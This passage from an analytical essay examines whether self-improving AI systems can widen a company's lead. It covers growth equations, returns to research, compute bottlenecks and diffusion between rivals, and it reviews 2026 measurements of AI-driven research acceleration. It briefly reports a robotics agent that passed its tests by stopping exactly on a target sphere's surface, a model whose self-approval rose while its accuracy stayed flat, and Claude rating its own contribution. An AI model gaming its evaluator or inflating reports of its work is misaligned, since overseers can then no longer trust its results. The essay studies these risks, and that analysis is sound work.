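Every fixed part limits how much the system can improve. If the weights are fixed, the same model writes every edit, and STOP's performance declined with weaker models, which shows how much depends on that model. A fixed evaluator can reward only what its tasks measure, and its scores can guide little further improvement in an agent that already passes most of them. If the compute budget is fixed, the system gets no extra rounds, however well it performs.

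The outer loop may matter less. In a side experiment, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues started with a random choice of parents and let the agents rewrite the selection rule. Every run soon arrived at a version of a well-known method for balancing promising options against untried ones. The average score across papers and robots was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the agents' own rules and 0.532 with the rule the researchers designed. None of these differences was statistically significant.

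Designers can expand what a system can change about itself, but they cannot remove every limit. *Dalek* (Xie, 2026) describes an agent system that can rebuild even the runtime that executes it, but the host computer's processing, storage and networking remain outside its control.

These limits offer little reassurance. The experiments used models that were at least a year old by December 2026, and the same designs may do better with stronger ones. A company that runs a self-editing scaffold also isn't bound by the experiments' limits, because it can retrain the model, replace the tests and buy more chips. When an argument about the balance of power treats a company as the agent, the inventory has to cover everything the company can change.

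### When self-modification runs out of room

A short mathematical argument makes the link between fixed parts and limited growth more exact. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, consider an agent that revises its work round after round. Let V₀ be the quality of the work at the start, B the highest quality that the agent can reach, and g₁, g₂, g₃ and so on the expected gain in each round. The gains cannot add up to more than the room available:

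g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + … ≤ B − V₀

If the work starts at 0.2 and the ceiling is 1, all future gains add up to at most 0.8. At most eight rounds can then gain 0.1 or more, and the gains must eventually shrink towards zero. If every round gained at least some fixed amount, however small, quality would eventually pass any fixed ceiling, so sustained improvement is possible only if the ceiling keeps rising. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues connect the ceiling to the set of edits the agent can make. Self-revision levels off while that set stays the same and might continue if the set grows, although it can still level off if each expansion brings less improvement than the one before.

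They then ask what follows when the weights are frozen but the agent can rewrite its scaffold. They assume that a new scaffold can make new edits possible. For example, an agent might write and keep a script for testing code in isolation, which lets it check patches that it couldn't check before. They also assume that the weights set a limit no scaffold can pass. Under these assumptions, frozen weights guarantee that improvement eventually ends, but not that it ends soon or proceeds smoothly until then. AI companies' safety frameworks mostly call for a new assessment after a training event, so a system that rewrites its scaffold between assessments could gain abilities that nobody has examined.

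The algebra is sound and has been checked by computer, but it is less clear how much the result applies to real systems. Any score with a maximum of 100 per cent has to flatten eventually, so a flat benchmark curve can mean either that the agent has stopped improving or that the benchmark has no harder tasks left. The result also doesn't establish how high the plateau is or how long the agent takes to reach it, which a rival would want to know. The Darwin Gödel Machine went from 20 to 50 per cent with frozen weights, and a jump of that size before the plateau could upset a balance of power.

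The paper's data fit the theory but don't confirm it. Two Claude models had up to four rounds to fix each of 55 software problems, and the stronger model's average gain fell from 0.156 to 0.068 to 0.029 in successive rounds of revision. But gains would shrink even without a ceiling, because solved problems leave nothing to gain and the unsolved ones are harder. The authors also studied 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. In 70 per cent of the sessions with more than one saved change, the changes got smaller as the session went on. Human programmers showed the same pattern in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools, so it may just be how editing works. A better test, which the authors describe but have not run, would keep one model fixed and add abilities to its scaffold one at a time, up to an agent that makes and keeps its own tools.

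They also show why running more copies is a limited remedy. Picking the best of several agents' answers lets a group reach its best member's limit sooner, but not exceed it. A majority vote can beat the best member only if the agents fail on different tasks. In their test, 30 workers from one model family tended to fail on the same problems, and the majority vote got 23 of the 55 problems wrong. A leader that runs more copies of one model may therefore solve problems faster without being able to solve many more of them.

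### A better product or a better improver

A self-editing system that ends up with a higher score has produced a better product, but it has not necessarily become better at improving. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, stresses this distinction. It matters for the balance of power because a better product gives its owner a lead, and there is reason to expect that lead to grow if the system has also become better at improving.

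The record of a single run usually can't show whether the improver got better, because the system it works on changes too. Chen, Zhu and Zheng illustrate this with two systems, A and B, that both score zero. Suppose any improver would raise A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8. An observer who sees an early improver work on A and a later one work on B will wrongly conclude that the improver got much better. The solution is a swap test, in which researchers give the old and new improvers identical systems and the same budget, then compare what they produce.

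Few studies run a swap test with equal budgets. Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched for papers that used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant, up to mid-October 2026, and found 90 that described their own system in those terms and tested it. Of these, 26 claimed a better improver. Twenty-three of the 26 reported some relevant comparison, and 22 of those comparisons favoured the new method, but only four were swap tests with equal budgets. STOP, one of the four, helped one model and hurt two others. In MetaRSI, another of the four, the updated improver added 7.2 points to a system, compared with 4.9 for the original improver.

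Seven of the 26 instead compared a full run in which the improver could change with one in which it stayed frozen, as the ablations in Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents do. This comparison shows that letting the improver change improves results over the run, but it doesn't isolate the improver, since the two runs soon have different systems to work on. A proper swap test can also give a disappointing result. One compared an agent discovered by a system called AIDE² with the human-designed original, with three runs each. The discovered agent ended at 0.780 and the original at 0.782, and the developers called the result inconclusive.

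The count of four is more reliable than most of the review's other figures because the reviewers adopted an independent coder's classifications for the improver comparisons. An AI assistant did the first round of classification, and when a human coder disagreed with it on a random sample of papers, a third reader sided with the human in 174 of 177 cases. The count covers only published papers that use the phrase. Without a test, an improver may still have gotten better, but a rising curve isn't enough reason to accept the claim that it did.

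A rising curve may not even show a better product. Suppose a loop tries 99 changes, none of which helps, and keeps any change whose score beats the best so far. If the scores contain random noise, the loop will, on average, accept about four useless changes and report a gain of about two and a half standard deviations of that noise. Only a test on fresh tasks exposes the error. The review found such tests in 60 per cent of the 90 studies, though the share was 45 per cent in the sample that people checked. Only 22 per cent of studies tested the results of at least two runs.

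Some of the reviewed cases show what can go wrong when the evaluator is weak. In one robotics project, changes kept passing the tests for 123 rounds, but the robot never succeeded at the target task. The test counted the robot as having reached an object when it entered a sphere around that object, and the agent had learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface. In a separate study, a model judged its own answers, and its approval rate rose from 72 to 94 per cent while the share of correct answers stayed at 20 per cent.

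### A check to apply

Four questions cover most of what a reader needs to know about a system that its developers call self-improving.

- What may the system edit? Go through the weights, the scaffold, the improver, the evaluator, the outer loop and the compute budget one at a time, and include whatever the organisation around the system can change on its behalf.
- Who scores the edits? An evaluator that the system can neither rewrite nor learn to fool makes a reported gain believable. If the system marks its own work, look for a score from an independent source.
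- Does the gain persist? It should hold up on tasks that played no part in choosing the edits and in a second run from the same start. A gain that also survives a change of model will outlast the next upgrade.
- Does the new improver beat the old one from the same starting point and on equal compute? If nobody has tested this, the system may still give its owner a lead, but its rising scores are no evidence that the lead will widen by itself.

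## Work out whether a lead grows or shrinks

If an agent has an editable improver and a small lead over its rivals, that lead may grow, hold steady or shrink. A simple growth equation shows which to expect when the agents work separately, but the answer can change once ideas spread between them.

### The growth equation

Let P be an agent's capability, measured here as the number of AI researchers of some fixed skill that it can run on its present chips. Better software raises P because each researcher then needs less computing power. In the usual model, the speed of progress depends on the level already reached:

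dP/dt = kPⁿ

The left side is the speed at which P rises, and k scales that speed. The exponent n measures the returns to research. A 1 per cent rise in P makes further progress about n per cent faster. If n is 1, doubling P doubles the speed, and growth is exponential. As P rises, its percentage growth rate falls if n is below 1 and increases if n is above 1. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes equations of this kind as the common approach in recent work on self-improving AI.

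In this example, two agents have the same n and the same k of 0.1 a year. The leader starts at 1.2 and the follower at 1.0. After eight years, their values are as follows.

| n | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.24 | 1.96 | 1.14 | 1.9 years |
| 1 | 2.67 | 2.23 | 1.20 | 1.8 years |
| 2 | 30 | 5 | 6 | 1.7 years |

Dividing the equation by P gives the percentage growth rate, kPⁿ⁻¹. If n is above 1, the more capable agent has the higher rate, so the ratio between leader and follower grows. If n is below 1, the follower has the higher rate, so the ratio shrinks.

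The lead in time stays constant in all three cases because both agents move along the same curve. When n is 2, the follower starts with five-sixths of the leader's capability and ends with one-sixth, while staying 1.7 years behind. So a government that hears its companies are "still only twenty months behind" learns little about whether they can restrain the leader.

If capability doubles at a steady rate and rivals follow the same path as the leader, the ratio of the leader's capability to a rival's equals 2 raised to the power of the lead time divided by the doubling time. A six-month lead gives a ratio of 1.4 if capability doubles every year, 4 if it doubles every three months, and 64 if it doubles every month. The leader gets far ahead only if the doubling time is much shorter than its lead time.

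### What an editable improver adds

An agent with an editable improver may be able to raise k or n for itself alone. Suppose two agents both start at level 1, with n equal to 1 and k equal to 0.1, and one rewrites its improver so that its k becomes 0.2. After eight years it is ahead by 2.2 to 1, and the other would need eight more years to reach the leader's current level. Both have grown steadily, at about 22 and 11 per cent a year. A balance of power can thus fail without an intelligence explosion, though much of the debate about self-improving AI is over whether one is possible.

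Raising n can be hard to tell apart from raising k. If the first agent keeps k at 0.1 but raises n to 2, it reaches 5.0 after eight years. The agent that doubled k reaches 4.95, so a capability test that year would give them almost the same score. One year later, the first agent is at 10 and the other is at 6.

Diminishing returns limit the lead a faster improver can gain. If n is 0.5 for both agents, doubling one agent's k gives a ratio of 1.65 after eight years, and the ratio can never pass 4. The leader would be stronger than any single rival, but in a field of ten otherwise equal agents, the other nine would still outweigh it if they could combine. If n is 1, the same doubling makes the ratio grow without limit.

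### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers usually estimate n from its parts. The research group behind Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses a model with two opposing effects. More research effort speeds up progress, though some of it is wasted when researchers duplicate one another's work. Meanwhile, each discovery makes the next one harder to find. Let λ be the strength of the first effect and β the strength of the second. Once AI does all the research, effort rises in step with P, and the exponent becomes

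n = 1 + λ − β

So n is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, or equivalently when the ratio r = λ/β is above 1.

The best older data came from the chess program Stockfish, whose developers record every test they run. Epoch AI estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so r could be above or below the threshold. Estimates for the whole American economy are around 0.3. Newer figures for AI are higher. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. The review has 22 authors, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. By the review's calculations, values like these would make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, provided that r stayed as high and nothing else got in the way.

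An r of 1.9 is less explosive than the example with n equal to 2. Because of duplicated work, λ is at most 1, so n is at most 1.47 when r is 1.9 and at most 1.17 when r is 1.2. With n at 1.47, the ratio between the two agents in the table would grow from 1.2 to only 1.35 in eight years. The calculation by Chan and colleagues is so dramatic because AI software improves much faster than a k of 0.1 implies.

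### Two feedback loops

These estimates of r apply when AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that also applies while people still do part of it. Their central variable is algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when it takes less computing power to train a model to a given level. They ask how much faster efficiency improves when it is 1 per cent higher, with staff and chips held fixed.

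Efficiency can affect its own growth through two loops. The self-feedback loop is direct: past discoveries make new ones easier or, more often, harder. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, this loop's strength is well below 1. The core loop runs through the AI itself. Better algorithms make more capable models, which then find better algorithms. Its strength is the product of its two links. Acceleration sustains itself when

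self-feedback + (efficiency's effect on capability × capability's effect on research) > 1

Suppose the self-feedback loop has a strength of 0.6. If a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises capability by 2 per cent, and each 1 per cent gain in capability makes research 0.25 per cent faster, the core loop adds 0.5. The total is 1.1, so progress accelerates. This total plays the same role as n in the growth equation.

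To quantify the condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. One point on it separates Claude Opus 4.7 from Opus 4.8. They ask whether gaining one point speeds up research enough to produce at least one more. They assume that a given percentage increase in research effort eventually produces the same percentage increase in algorithmic efficiency, because both have roughly tripled each year. Data on past models suggest that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. An extra point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15 per cent to lead to another.

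The best available estimate is that each point makes engineers about 9 per cent more productive. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later reported being four times as productive with AI, which comes to 9 per cent a point. At 15 per cent a point, the same 16 points would have made them more than nine times as productive. On these numbers, each point gained leads to a little under 0.6 of a further point, so each gain is smaller than the last.

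The comparison between 15 and 9 per cent is less certain than it looks. The 9 per cent is an average over a period in which the benefit of each point was probably rising, so the latest models may be closer to the threshold than the average implies. In addition, one newer estimate puts the improvement in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that estimate in the same formula lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, and 9 would then be enough. Other corrections go the opposite way. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Research effort has probably also begun to grow faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold.

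Crossing the threshold may also bring only a temporary burst of growth. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost 50 dollars, and AI can improve only one of them. A tenfold improvement cuts the total from 100 dollars to 55, but further improvements to that process can never bring the total below 50. The burst ends unless AI also starts to improve the other process. The important question for a rival is how far ahead the leader gets before the burst ends.

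### Fast growth and self-amplifying growth

Burtsev describes the same feedback with a reproduction number, much like the number epidemiologists use for how many people each infected person goes on to infect. Let g be the amount by which a small gain in capability could raise research productivity, c the operational closure (the share of that benefit that reaches the next system), and h the amount by which the same gain makes further progress harder. Then

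R = cg/h

If R is above 1, a small gain leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. If R is below 1, the effect fades. Cunningham and colleagues' figure of just under 0.6 is in effect a rough estimate of R. If there is no delay between cycles and the three quantities stay constant, the model reduces to the growth equation with n = 1 + cg − h, so n is above 1 exactly when R is.

Suppose a gain could make a company's research 30 per cent more productive, but only two-thirds of that benefit survives and further progress becomes 25 per cent harder. R is then 0.2 divided by 0.25, or 0.8. If the company improves its testing and review so that 95 per cent of the benefit survives, R rises to 1.14. The company has then crossed the threshold without a better model, and a rival that tracked only the company's models would miss the change.

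In Burtsev's basic model, extra staff and chips speed up the discovery of improvements but also bring the harder problems sooner, so R stays the same. Fast progress therefore doesn't prove self-amplification. Generous funding, which works like a higher k, can give a company a large lead, but that lead does not amplify itself.

R can also fall back below 1 as research gets harder. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, it rises slightly above 1 for a while, then drops back below it well before AI reaches a level meant to represent general human competence. AI still reaches that level after 13 years, instead of the 24 it would take without feedback. The parameters are illustrative, but the scenario shows how a brief period of amplification can produce an advance that lasts after R falls.

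### How long each cycle takes

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but real systems improve in steps. A company has to find an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work before the next round can benefit. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time".

In the example with n equal to 2, the continuous equation makes the leader's capability 6 times the follower's after eight years. If each agent can apply its gains only once a year, the leader reaches 5.8 and the follower 3.2, a ratio of 1.8. The leader's capability also becomes infinite after eight years and four months in the continuous version, but always stays finite in the yearly one. Ord proves that capability can grow without limit in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough, however large each step is. He thinks that is highly unlikely in practice. Growth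 can still be faster than exponential, which is enough to widen a lead.

Burtsev similarly concludes that a small lead can grow by at most a factor of R per cycle, however many chips and staff a company adds. At an R of 1.14, a 5 per cent lead takes more than five cycles to become a 10 per cent lead. That is over two and a half years if each cycle lasts six months, but about eleven weeks if each lasts two weeks.

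Both speeds are realistic for different parts of a system. Chan and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs take three months or more, while the Darwin Gödel Machine completed 80 rounds of scaffold edits in about two weeks. Scaffold edits may therefore create a lead in the time between two training runs, although gains levelled off in the experiments with frozen weights. Companies can also improve an existing model repeatedly after its main training, and more efficient methods would shorten the main training itself. It is unclear how much either approach can achieve.

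### The shortage of chips

Perhaps the best objection to an explosion driven by software alone is that even millions of AI researchers would have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that the strength of this objection depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. If researchers can make up for scarce chips by designing better tests, more AI labour keeps speeding up research. If every idea needs its own large test, extra researchers end up waiting for chips. In that case, the core loop weakens towards zero, and n falls to the strength of self-feedback alone. An explosion would then require self-feedback above 1, but if self-feedback were that strong, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI.

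To find out which case is closer to the truth, Whitfill and Wu studied how four AI companies changed their mix of research chips and staff as chips became cheaper relative to wages, using 27 yearly observations from between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when one input can readily replace the other and 0 when it cannot replace it at all. Their estimate was 2.58 in the basic model. When they counted experiments close to the size of the largest models instead of raw computing power, it was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

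The two results support opposite conclusions, and the data are too weak to show which is right. For lack of better figures, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. They warn that both estimates could be wrong if that ratio changed much. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with that assumption.

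The most detailed reply to the objection is Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It points out that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a company can run more experiments on the same chips. Over the previous ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of chips, so the number of experiments the world could run near the size of the largest models fell. Progress in algorithms did not slow, though it should have if, as a sceptic might argue, only experiments of that size matter.

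The note calculates that, if the objection is right, economists' estimates for other industries would cap AI software progress at between 2 and 100 times its present speed, however many researchers a company added and however clever they were. A common estimate for American manufacturing gives a cap of about 6. Forethought considers a cap below 10 implausible, partly because the industrial estimates come from adding more workers, not smarter or faster ones. That judgement is informed by conversations with AI researchers, not by measurement. The note concludes that a shortage of chips would probably not limit progress until late in a software intelligence explosion, and it gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance of an explosion that multiplies the effective computing power for training by at least 100,000 within a year. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and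 Houlden, puts the chance of more than three years of AI progress happening in less than one year at about 60 per cent, and of more than ten years' progress at about 20 per cent.

A balance could fail well short of that. Suppose two companies are level, progress can speed up at most sixfold, and one company automates its research six months before the other. In those six months it makes three years of progress at the old pace, while its rival makes half a year's, so it leads by two and a half years. When the rival automates too, the gap stops growing, and the rival needs five months to cover it at the new speed. A low cap can thus stop a lead from compounding, but the leader may have time to exploit the lead before the cap starts to help the follower.

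### Catching up by copying

So far the agents have worked separately. Followers also gain from published papers, departing staff, access to the leader's products and theft. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that closes a gap G at speed

a + dG

Here a is the speed of the follower's own research, and d is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month through diffusion, the spread of the leader's improvements. Because d is a share of the gap, the follower gains less from diffusion as the gap closes.

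If the leader stops, the follower's speed starts at a + dG and decays at rate d as the gap closes. The follower draws level when there is nothing left to copy and its speed has fallen to a. Setting (a + dG)e^(−dT) equal to a gives the catch-up time:

T = ln(1 + dG/a) / d

Suppose a follower is 40 units behind. Its own research covers 1 unit a month, and copying closes a tenth of the remaining gap each month. The follower takes 16 months to catch up, rather than the eight its starting speed of 5 units a month would suggest, because copying adds less as the gap shrinks.

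In Gan's calibration, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped advancing. It closes 10.6 per cent of the gap each month, and diffusion accounts for 81 per cent of its initial progress. Both durations are judgements from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the two percentages are derived from them, so none of these figures measures how fast ideas spread in practice. The model is more useful for comparing followers. A follower with the same lag that relies entirely on its own research catches up in six months, because it doesn't slow down as it gets closer. Two rivals that are equally far behind can therefore differ greatly in how well they check a leader.

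Growing stocks of chips shorten the catch-up time even while the gap in capability stays fixed. In the same calibration, both sides pause but keep adding chips. A follower that secretly resumes at the start of the pause needs 12 months to reach the leader, but it needs 8.6 months if it resumes after a year and 5.7 if it resumes after two. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to notice and respond, so the two sides need increasingly intensive monitoring. With Gan's illustrative payoffs and monitoring costs, they would be willing to pay for enough monitoring until about month 19, or until month 32 if it cost half as much.

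The leader usually keeps moving, and if its speed v is constant, the gap settles at (v − a)/d. In the 40-unit example, a leader moving at 5 units a month stays 40 units ahead. If it rewrites its improver and doubles its speed to 10, the gap settles at 90. If it keeps its old speed but uses secrecy to halve diffusion, the gap settles at 80. Better security can therefore widen a lead almost as much as doubling the speed of research.

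Diffusion can also keep the lead from growing indefinitely between the two agents with k of 0.2 and 0.1. Without it, their ratio reached 2.2 after eight years and kept growing. If the follower also copies the leader at a rate of 0.5 a year, with the gap measured as the logarithm of the ratio, the ratio levels off at about 1.22.

When n is above 1, the leader's speed keeps rising, and a fixed rate of copying may not be enough. For two agents with the same k and n, combining the growth equation with diffusion shows that a small lead widens when

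(n − 1) × growth rate > d

With Gan's figure for d and an n of 1.47, the lead widens only if capability doubles in less than about three months. If growth is slower, copying shrinks the lead. With an n of 1.17, the threshold drops to about one month. These are the highest values of n consistent with the estimates of r, so the true thresholds may be even shorter.

Copying could slow just when it matters most. If a company uses its best model only for its own research, rivals have no product to study, and the company doesn't have to publish the changes it makes to its improver. Copying software also doesn't give a follower more chips, so even with perfect copies of the leader's software, it may still run fewer AI researchers.

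### When sharing speeds up the whole group

Diffusion can also make the whole group advance faster. Burtsev extends the reproduction number to several research organisations by adding the effect of each one's gains on the others' research. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.8, so neither can amplify its own gains, but each also gains 0.3 for every unit the other gains. If both gain one unit, in the next cycle each gets 0.8 from its own work and 0.3 from its rival's. That adds up to 1.1, so the two companies' gains grow each cycle.

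The gap between the two companies' gains shrinks at the same time. If only the first company gains a unit, then in the next cycle it gains 0.8 and its rival gains 0.3, so the gap falls from 1 to 0.5. In the cycle after that, the gap falls to 0.25. Over the same cycles, the sum of their gains rises from 1 to 1.1 and then 1.21. This growth requires each company to learn from the other. If the first learns from the second but gives nothing back, the gains eventually die out.

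Burtsev's own scenarios show a similar effect. Three organisations that share freely, each with an R below 1, go from general human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years. Three that share little take 6.1 years, even though one of the three starts with an R of exactly 1 and the group that shares freely puts in a fifth less effort. These numbers are again illustrative.

How sharing affects the balance of power depends on who takes part. Two companies that exchange ideas are likely to stay close to each other, but a third company outside the exchange, with an R of 0.8, keeps falling further behind. So do the people and governments that oversee all three, unless their own work speeds up too.

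## Compare the theory with the measured pace of AI research

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop from better AI to faster AI research into three stages. Better models supply more research labour, the extra labour raises total research effort (which also depends on chips for experiments), and the extra effort leads to better models. In 2026, AI companies and outside evaluators published figures relevant to different parts of this loop. Code counts and agent hours are evidence about the first stage, while benchmark trends reflect all three stages and everything else that affects progress.

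### How much of the work AI does

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and Claude wrote most of it. The increase was recent. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, puts the multiple at 2.5 in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 in the first quarter of 2026.

Code is only part of research, so Anthropic also tried to estimate how much of the whole job AI does in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from July's work logs, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model then rated AI's part in it on a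 scale devised by Epoch AI. The scale runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, the AI does most of the task from a high-level instruction while people supervise.

By these ratings, Claude led about 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work involved at least collaboration between people and AI, and none of it was fully autonomous. Because Claude was rating its own contribution, the 26 per cent may be too high, but the ratings could still show the trend if Claude was equally generous in both months.

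Even an accurate share would not directly show how much faster research has become. Suppose the 26 per cent refers to staff time, the AI-led part now takes no time, and everything else takes as long as before. Research would then be only 1.35 times as fast. The gain may be larger, since AI also helps with most of the remaining work, but the slowest steps still limit the overall speed. At Anthropic, human review of code has become one of those steps, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

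OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000 worth.

The figure of 3.1 measures running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds as much to it as one that spends eight hours finding a better training method. The agents also still seem to depend on people. In OpenAI's data covering six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but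 the company's supply of chips had also grown. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these counts.

### From more code to faster research

Kwa's analysis is a careful attempt to work out what eight times as much code is worth. It treats research as a combination of coding and everything else, such as thinking, reading and discussing results. If people spent a share β of their time on coding before AI, and code output has since risen by a factor M, then in the simplest model their research output rises by

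U = M^β

With β at one half and M at 8, U is about 2.8. This assumes that AI gives no help with anything except code.

In Kwa's cases, U stays between about 2.75 and 3.1 however easily code can replace other work, because researchers shift their time in response. If code is of little use without more thinking, they spend less time coding. Output could then have risen eightfold only if AI made each hour of coding much more productive, by a factor of 23 in one case, and that frees a lot of time for thinking. If code can easily replace other work, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a smaller gain per hour is enough to explain the eightfold rise.

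A bigger problem is that a line of code in 2026 may be worth less than a line in 2023. In a randomised trial METR ran in early 2025, programmers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Adjusting for that, and for AI's smaller contribution to high-stakes code, lowers Kwa's estimate to around 2. People also write code they would never have bothered with before, such as a web page to monitor their agents. Kwa settles on about 2.5, and notes that others at METR disagree.

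Making researchers 2.5 times as productive speeds up research by a factor of less than 2.5, because experiments also need chips. Kwa borrows a rule of thumb that research speed is proportional to labour productivity to the power 0.55. By that rule, a productivity multiplier (U) of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take a U of about 3.5.

Researchers give higher numbers when asked directly. Anthropic's staff reported their fourfold gain in March, and informal reports later in the year put it at about twelvefold. But in METR's 2025 trial, programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. They had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff have now, so the staff may not be making the same mistake. Still, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it gave the company's staff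 survey little weight, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and programmers' past misjudgement of their own speed.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most informative measurement so far is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which starts with the models. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models.

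METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

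METR also guessed that AI assistance caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Without people, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

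The 80 per cent figure matters most for the feedback loop but is the hardest for outsiders to check. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement. It is some reassurance that METR took no payment for the work and was free to disclose that the redactions had affected its evidence. The redactions are also an example of a leading developer deliberately slowing diffusion.

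Outside access added detail to Anthropic's own account. In August, the company stated in a public document that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

The published scores also allow a less dramatic interpretation. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a one-off jump fits it quite well. In this interpretation, the jump came with Anthropic's Mythos models, and progress afterwards was about 1.6 times as fast as before. Such a jump could come from a single large advance that might not be repeated. It explains the scores of released models even more easily, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential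 RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models make a jump alone hard to believe.

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4, and the reason is unclear. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

If the doubling is real, Anthropic's researchers must have become much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026) estimates the increase in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability comes from better algorithms and from more chips for training. Since growth in chips did not speed up, algorithms must have improved two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both experiments and labour, and if the two matter equally, labour productivity has to rise by the square of that,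 or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's estimate to roughly tenfold.

Cotra's figure is four times Kwa's estimate for the same company. They differ partly because Kwa used data from the spring, while Cotra's figure describes the autumn, and because Kwa counted only help with coding. But much of the difference comes from assumptions about how labour, chips and harder problems combine, which nobody has measured well.

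### Judgement about what matters

Benchmarks may also overstate what the models can do. Epoch AI has been testing them on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects, and judging the results by the standard it expects of people. In November 2026, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported that none of six models met that standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two are almost level on Epoch AI's capability index.

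Most of the models' failures were errors of judgement. They recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt, and had trouble telling which findings were important. They also tended to prefer their own work to better work by people, which is another reason to be wary of Claude's ratings of Claude.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) suggests why models do better on benchmarks than on this kind of work. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for them. Optimising a training program is also easy to grade, so the models may be better at AI research than at producing Epoch AI's reports. A laboratory can also use models that execute well but have weak judgement by letting people choose what to pursue, as OpenAI does. The speed of the loop is then limited by how quickly those people can make good choices.

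### Why a doubled pace does not settle whether the loop feeds itself

Code counts and agent hours measure research inputs, while the slope of benchmark scores measures output, whatever its cause. None of these shows how much of the latest gain in AI capability came from the previous gain.

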